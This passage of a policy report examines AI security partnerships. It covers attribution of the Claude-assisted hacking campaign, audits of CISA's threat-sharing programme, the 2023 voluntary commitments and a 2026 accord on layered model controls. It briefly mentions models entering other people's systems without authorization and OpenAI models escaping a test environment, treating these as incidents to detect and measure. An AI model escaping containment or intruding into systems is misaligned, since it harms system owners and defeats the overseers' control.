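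Journalists and analysts soon overstated or garbled the story. CyberScoop reported in its opening sentence that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had confirmed only a few intrusions. Within about a week, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* treated Chinese responsibility as a fact. A company that accuses a state should therefore expect others to drop its caveats, and should state the number of confirmed break-ins and how confident it is in the headline or first paragraph.

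Beijing's public reaction was mild. At a press conference the next day, a reporter asked about the accusation, wrongly describing the campaign as targeting Anthropic itself. The spokesman, Lin Jian, said he was not familiar with the details, called such accusations groundless and repeated that China opposes hacking, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025). When Britain sanctioned two Chinese companies over cyber-attacks a month later, the ministry said in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the UK’s Sanctions on Two China-based Companies* (2025) that it "strongly deplores" the move. China seems to object more strongly when a government makes the accusation and imposes a penalty.

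The report does not appear to have done lasting damage to relations, since the two presidents agreed to hold AI talks six months later. American agencies made an official accusation in their distillation advisory of 8 September 2026, writing that the copying was done "likely with Chinese government awareness", and China told the United States to refrain from "smears", according to La Nación's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026). The leaders still agreed on the incident channel less than three weeks later. But both accusations came while the governments wanted to talk, and the same report might have a very different effect if published during a naval standoff.

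### Can a company be a neutral source?

Anthropic would have struggled to present itself as neutral in 2025, because it worked for the Pentagon and did not allow sales to China. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". These facts don't make the accusation false, but they give Beijing an easy reason to dismiss it.

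Cutting these ties would make a company look more independent but could make its accusations less accurate. A made-up example shows why. Suppose investigators are 80% sure that a state group is responsible, which is odds of 4 to 1. They can update the odds with each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the state did it ÷ chance if it did not)

The hackers' working hours fit the state group. The chance of seeing this is 90% if the group is guilty and 50% if an impostor is copying it, so the odds of guilt rise from 4 to 4 × (0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 7.2, a probability of about 88%. Suppose instead that an intelligence agency has intercepted an order for the attack. It might find such an order half the time if the state were guilty and 1% of the time if not. The odds would then rise from 4 to 4 × (0.5 ÷ 0.01) = 200, a probability of more than 99%.

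The intercept would settle the matter for the company, but the agency will almost never let anyone publish it. A foreign government would see only the working hours and a company with close links to American intelligence, so the information that makes an accusation most reliable does little to make it more believable abroad.

A company's reports can also be biased even if every accusation in them is correct. Because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, its threat reports could expose Chinese hackers but not American military ones. These reports are no longer rare, and one published in September 2026 covered more than 30 numbered threat groups. A foreign government could reasonably ask how many groups it would have listed if Anthropic had also been able to report on the United States.

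A company can get around this problem by publishing the evidence without naming a state. Other defenders can then look for the same traces and judge for themselves who was responsible. But detailed evidence also shows the hackers how the company caught them, and journalists will probably guess the country anyway.

An independent investigator could name the state behind a cyberattack. Microsoft proposed an international body for this in 2017, modelled partly on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, but nobody has created one with that authority. Such a body would need customer records from companies and secrets from intelligence services, and neither would readily hand them over. Security firms from several countries could review a case together without a treaty, though many of them also sell to governments.

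Zelikow and colleagues want a government institution that can work inside the companies while protecting their secrets. They would limit the most sensitive work to a small circle of allies, with wider circles for AI producers and for other concerned countries. This arrangement would probably make attribution more accurate, but it would do little to persuade China, which would see the inner circle as an alliance against it.

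A government can also raise the evidence privately before anyone publishes it, perhaps through the new US-China channel. The accused state could then stop the attack or explain an accident without public embarrassment. But it could also use the warning to destroy evidence. Officials might also hold back a true report because a summit was approaching, leaving other victims exposed.

None of these methods makes a company both fully informed and fully neutral, so it should divide the work with governments. It can publish what the hackers did and how to detect them as soon as that is safe, and let a government name the state responsible unless outsiders can check enough of the evidence themselves. It should apply the same rule to every country. An outside auditor with a security clearance could report each year how often the company delayed or withheld a report because a government, including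 its own, asked it to.

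## Judging whether a partnership works

A partnership can hold regular meetings and test every new model without preventing any harm. Its members may not notice, because they see their own work but often don't learn what happened to the warnings they sent. To judge the partnership, a reviewer has to find out who received the information and what they did with it.

### Four levels of evidence

| Level | What the reviewer asks | Good evidence | What can mislead |
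|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | What did the partners do? | Both sides' records of meetings, tests and reports | Totals rise if staff split one report into three |
| Use | Who acted on the information, and how soon? | A closed account, a repaired flaw or a postponed launch | Recipients may politely call everything useful |
| Effect | What harm did this avert, or how much sooner did help arrive? | A comparison with what would have happened anyway | Attacks that never happen leave no record |
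| Cost | What did both sides lose? | Budgets, staff hours, leaks and lost sales | Each side may count only its own costs |

Partners usually publish activity figures because these are the easiest to collect. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 doesn't show how many serious faults developers fixed, if any. A count can also rise for bad reasons. If a developer's safeguards get worse, more people will misuse its model and the developer will send more reports.

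A reviewer can work through the levels in five steps:

1. Before the partnership starts, record how long a warning takes to reach the people who need it. Later reviews will need this for comparison.
2. Get a list of everything the partners shared from each side, and check that the lists match.
3. Pick items at random and follow each one to its recipients. If the partners choose the items, they will offer their successes.
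4. Where somebody acted, find out whether they would have learned of the danger anyway, and when.
5. Add up both sides' costs, including sales that a company lost because a test delayed a release.

Suppose the partners exchanged 1,000 reports last year and a reviewer checks what happened to 100 of them. Recipients acted on 12, and in four of those cases they would otherwise have learned of the problem too late. This suggests that about 40 of the 1,000 reports made a difference. If the partnership costs $6 million a year, each of those 40 cost about $150,000. That is a small amount to spend on stopping an attack on a hospital, but a lot for closing a spam account.

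With only four cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the number of useful reports runs from about 10 to 100, so each useful report could cost anywhere from $60,000 to $600,000. The reviewer should publish this range and follow more reports if the decision depends on a more precise figure.

Sampling works badly for rare disasters, because a partnership against biological attacks, for example, might go ten years without an attack to prevent. The partners can still run drills in which an agency sends a realistic fake warning, without notice, and times how long the developer takes to find the right accounts. Drills measure readiness rather than harm averted, but they can reveal problems such as a developer having only one person with a security clearance and no cover when that person is away.

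### The precedent of Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 to carry out part of the 2015 Act. Companies and agencies submit cyber threat indicators in a machine-readable format, and the system sends them to the other participants in real time for free. AIS is the best-documented precedent for an AI partnership because the Act required inspectors general, government departments' internal auditors, to review this sharing every two years.

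In 2019 and 2020, CISA reported 13% more participants in the programme from outside the federal government and over 15% more from inside it. But the inspector general's office at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG, 2022) reviewed those years and found that the programme had made limited progress on the quality of its information and that most indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them.

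The number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, as The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* reported, and the number of indicators fell by 93%. For a September 2024 audit covering 2021 and 2022, the inspector general's auditors compared CISA's records of participants and indicators with those of earlier years and examined its spending and efforts to recruit members. They repeatedly tried to interview CISA's senior executives, without success.

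| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The auditors mainly blamed poor outreach. According to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, CISA had no strategy for recruiting organisations to contribute data, and in May 2022 it stopped promoting AIS without explanation. One major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. CISA also abandoned a planned online marketplace and a guide to promoting the service. It could not give the auditors a detailed account of what it spent in 2021 and 2022.

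The pause in outreach probably explains less of the decline than the audit implies. The largest drop in participants came in 2021, before CISA paused its promotion. The largest drop in indicators came in 2022, when few participants left, but one was a federal agency that had supplied about nine million indicators. That agency had unspecified security concerns about moving its data to AIS. Better advertising would not have kept it, though someone could have asked what would resolve those concerns.

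DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) covers the next two years, including the apparent recovery in 2024. Almost all of the growth came from one cybersecurity company that joined in March 2024. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million indicators. That total is the sum of the two collections, so an indicator in both appears to be counted twice.

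The number of participants can also understate the programme's reach, because some of them are industry sharing centres that may each include hundreds of organisations, as CyberScoop pointed out. The programme could therefore lose many members and still reach most of the companies it needs to.

There is much less evidence on the other three levels. The auditors asked 135 participants how useful AIS was, and only ten replied, all of them private organisations. Those ten found it useful, but the people who answer such questions are probably the most satisfied. Other participants had told CISA that they struggled to pick out the indicators relevant to their industry.

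The auditors also had to establish whether CISA had used shared information to reduce threats. Officials said in general terms that it had, but their published answer gives no example of a prevented attack. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. At that rate, each indicator would have cost about $15 in 2022 and little more than $1 in 2024, but this drop does not show that AIS became more than ten times better at stopping attacks.

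CISA did weigh benefits against costs for a separate service that sent classified indicators to a small number of infrastructure companies. It shared 2,315 indicators in 2023 and none in 2024, after deciding that the service cost more in technology and staff than "any assumed successes warranted". The comparison was sensible, but CISA assumed the successes instead of measuring them.

By September 2025, CISA had not finished its new strategy to recruit members and measure the quality of what they shared. It also had no approved plan for AIS if the 2015 law expired. It told the auditors that it did not intend to close the service soon and expected to complete a cost-benefit study by 30 June 2026.

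Losing one member could harm a six-member AI partnership even more than it harmed AIS. Each member should therefore have a named official who asks about its complaints at least once a year, and an exit interview if it leaves.

### What companies did about their promises of 2023

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 had no inspector general. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from outside whether all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, had kept them.

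The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it. A company scored a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers scored each company separately and agreed on about 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

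The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored nothing. The average is 17% in the paper's summary but 22.9% in its detailed results, and the category comes last on either figure. The averages differ because the text lists Palantir, a data-analysis company, among those with no points, while the score tables give it full marks.

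The study's results on information sharing illustrate how a partnership can be active without being useful. All 16 companies had a forum for sharing information through a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an arrangement for giving the government information that was not already public. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since signed testing agreements, so this part of the study is out of date.

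A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Some of the 11 companies hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made pictures and sound, partly because those that make neither got the points automatically.

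Public documents also cannot show whether a security measure works, or whether the company would have adopted it without the promise. A company could raise its score just by publishing more. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough to show they were met, fit each company's line of business, and require a public report, perhaps after six months. That would help outsiders, but someone with access to the company's systems would still have to test the security measures.

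### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The White House tried again on 29 September 2026 with the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Later statements list xAI's owner, SpaceX, in its place. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

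1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry, and that keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
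4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", while Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described it as a statement of principles. NDTV Profit reported that the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn the four layers into law. A company that falsely claimed to have met its commitments might still face legal action for misleading customers or investors.

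In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Unlike the 2023 promises, the accord includes outside audits and a role for the board. But it repeats two of the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, makes the same promises as companies that mainly sell models. The auditors also report to the company's own board, although one aim of the accord is to give the public confidence.

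On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. The White House's wording, as reported by CNA, is firm on most points, but the companies only "will aim to" meet the deadline for the board review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

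The White House did not define success for any of these steps, so a reviewer could use tests like these:

| Promise and date | What would count as meeting it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team, 31 December 2026 | A named head who can take concerns directly to the board, with staff and a budget | A new name for an existing team |
| External auditor, 31 December 2026 | A signed contract that names the auditor, gives access to models and logs, and sets a date for the first report | Talks with a possible auditor |
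| Announced plan for technical controls, 31 December 2026 | A public list of controls with a date for each | A statement of principles |
| Minimum internal standards, 31 January 2027 | Written rules that a test can show someone has broken, already in force | A draft, or a promise to use "best practice" |
| Board committee review, 31 January 2027 | A meeting of directors who don't work for the company, with written findings and decisions | An item on a full board's agenda |

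A company that holds no board meeting by the end of January will not have broken its commitment, which was only to aim for one, but the reviewer should still record the step as not done. The reviewer should also check the auditor's independence, because the company pays the auditor. The board committee, rather than the managers who run the controls, should choose the auditor, and the auditor should disclose any other work it does for the company.

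Meeting all five dates would be evidence only of activity. If a company changed a control because of an audit, that would be evidence of use. To judge effect, a reviewer could look at incidents of models entering other people's systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents before the accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The number of incidents is hard to interpret, because better monitoring will find more of them. A better measure is the time between a model's first unauthorised action and its detection, which should fall if the controls work.

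The task force is not an ideal reviewer, because a company might hesitate to show an unflattering audit to two of its vice chairs. Emil Michael negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson's agency enforces antitrust law.

### Who can check a secret arrangement

Unlike the 2023 commitments and the accord, the government's August 2026 framework for testing models and the NSA's benchmark are secret, so someone with authorized access has to check them for everyone else.

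Inspectors general can read an agency's files and trace a warning from one office to the next. The 2015 law required the inspectors general of six departments and the intelligence community to report jointly, and DOJ OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* is one result. An AI partnership needs the same arrangement because a single report may pass through CAISI, the NSA and the Treasury. But inspectors general can only recommend changes, and the 2024 audit of AIS shows that senior officials can avoid them. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

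Congressional committees have more power. They can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and cut an agency's budget, and the intelligence committees regularly see classified material. In August 2026 the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing on how its models had escaped a test environment, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). But few members of Congress have staff who could judge the quality of a secret test of a model's hacking ability.

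The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the head of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

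The research centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors under this plan and already funds much of their work. An assessor that embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next contract. Congress could reduce this problem by giving the assessors a fixed budget for several years and the right to report directly to the intelligence committees.

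The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This would make a secret review much easier, because an inspector could compare each choice of partner with the published criteria.

AI companies have begun offering help to the public bodies that oversee national security work. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI promised these bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products. It also plans to test tools that help reviewers reconstruct how AI affected a government decision, including what officials typed in and what the model answered. The reviewers, not OpenAI, would control the evidence and findings.

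Such tools could be very useful, since a small oversight office cannot read millions of records by hand. But OpenAI sells AI to the agencies under review, and credits could make their overseers customers too. If an OpenAI model made a mistake, a similar model reviewing its work might miss it. The company intends its tools to work with other developers' models "where feasible", and an oversight body should insist on that compatibility. The body could accept the training, pay for its own software and have a second company's model check a sample. The offer concerns how governments use AI, so it would not help anyone judge whether OpenAI itself had passed on its warnings.

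Whoever reviews a partnership can usually publish the number of reports they followed, the share that led to action, the typical delay and the total cost, since these figures would rarely reveal a source or a trade secret.

### Warning signs

A reviewer who finds several of these should recommend changing the partnership or ending it:

- After a year, neither side can name a decision that it made differently because of something the other shared.
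- One member supplies most of the information, and nobody has a plan for its departure.
- A total jumps or collapses and the people who publish it can't explain why.
- Most members ignore the reviewer's questions, or senior officials will not meet the auditors.
- Companies report plenty about foreign hackers but almost nothing about faults in their own models.
- Nobody can give a full account of what the partnership costs.
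- Deadlines pass without a new date or an explanation. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) lists several that the administration had missed by April, including a Commerce Department review of state AI laws.
- The agency that sets a standard also applies it and grades the results.
- The partners report no mistakes, leaks or disagreements at all. In work this difficult, that usually means that nobody is looking for them or that people are afraid to write them down.
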